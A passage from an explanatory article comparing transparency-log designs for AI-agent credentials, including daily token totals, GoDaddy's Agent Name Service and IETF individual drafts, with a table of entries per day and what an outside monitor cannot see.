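An honest issuer could narrow this gap by logging how many tokens it signed under each grant every day. A total of 576 would reveal the intruder, and the log would grow by one entry a day per agent, or a million a day for a million agents. The total would not include tokens signed elsewhere with a stolen key.

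The closest system in use is GoDaddy's Agent Name Service. Burls describes its log as a public, production log of individual agent registrations. A registration shows that somebody registered an agent under a certain name, but not that the furniture maker has allowed the agent to order from a particular supplier.

For a million agents with five-minute tokens, except where the table gives another lifetime, the designs compare as follows:

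| Design | Entries a day | What an outside monitor cannot see | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 288 million | What agents do with their tokens | Individual drafts for agents; in use for website certificates |
| Batch roots | 1,440 roots, at one a minute | The names, permissions and dates in each credential | Individual draft (Burls, July 2026) |
| Private audit log | About 173 billion, with one-hour tokens and every check reported | Everything, unless the operator shares it | Individual draft (Yakung, March 2026) |
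| Agent registrations | One for each registration | Grants and tokens | In use at GoDaddy |
| Grants and their changes | About 156,000, with weekly approvals | Tokens issued under a genuine grant | A possible design, with GoDaddy's log as the nearest example |

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, so a draft's existence doesn't show that other engineers support it or that anyone has built what it describes.
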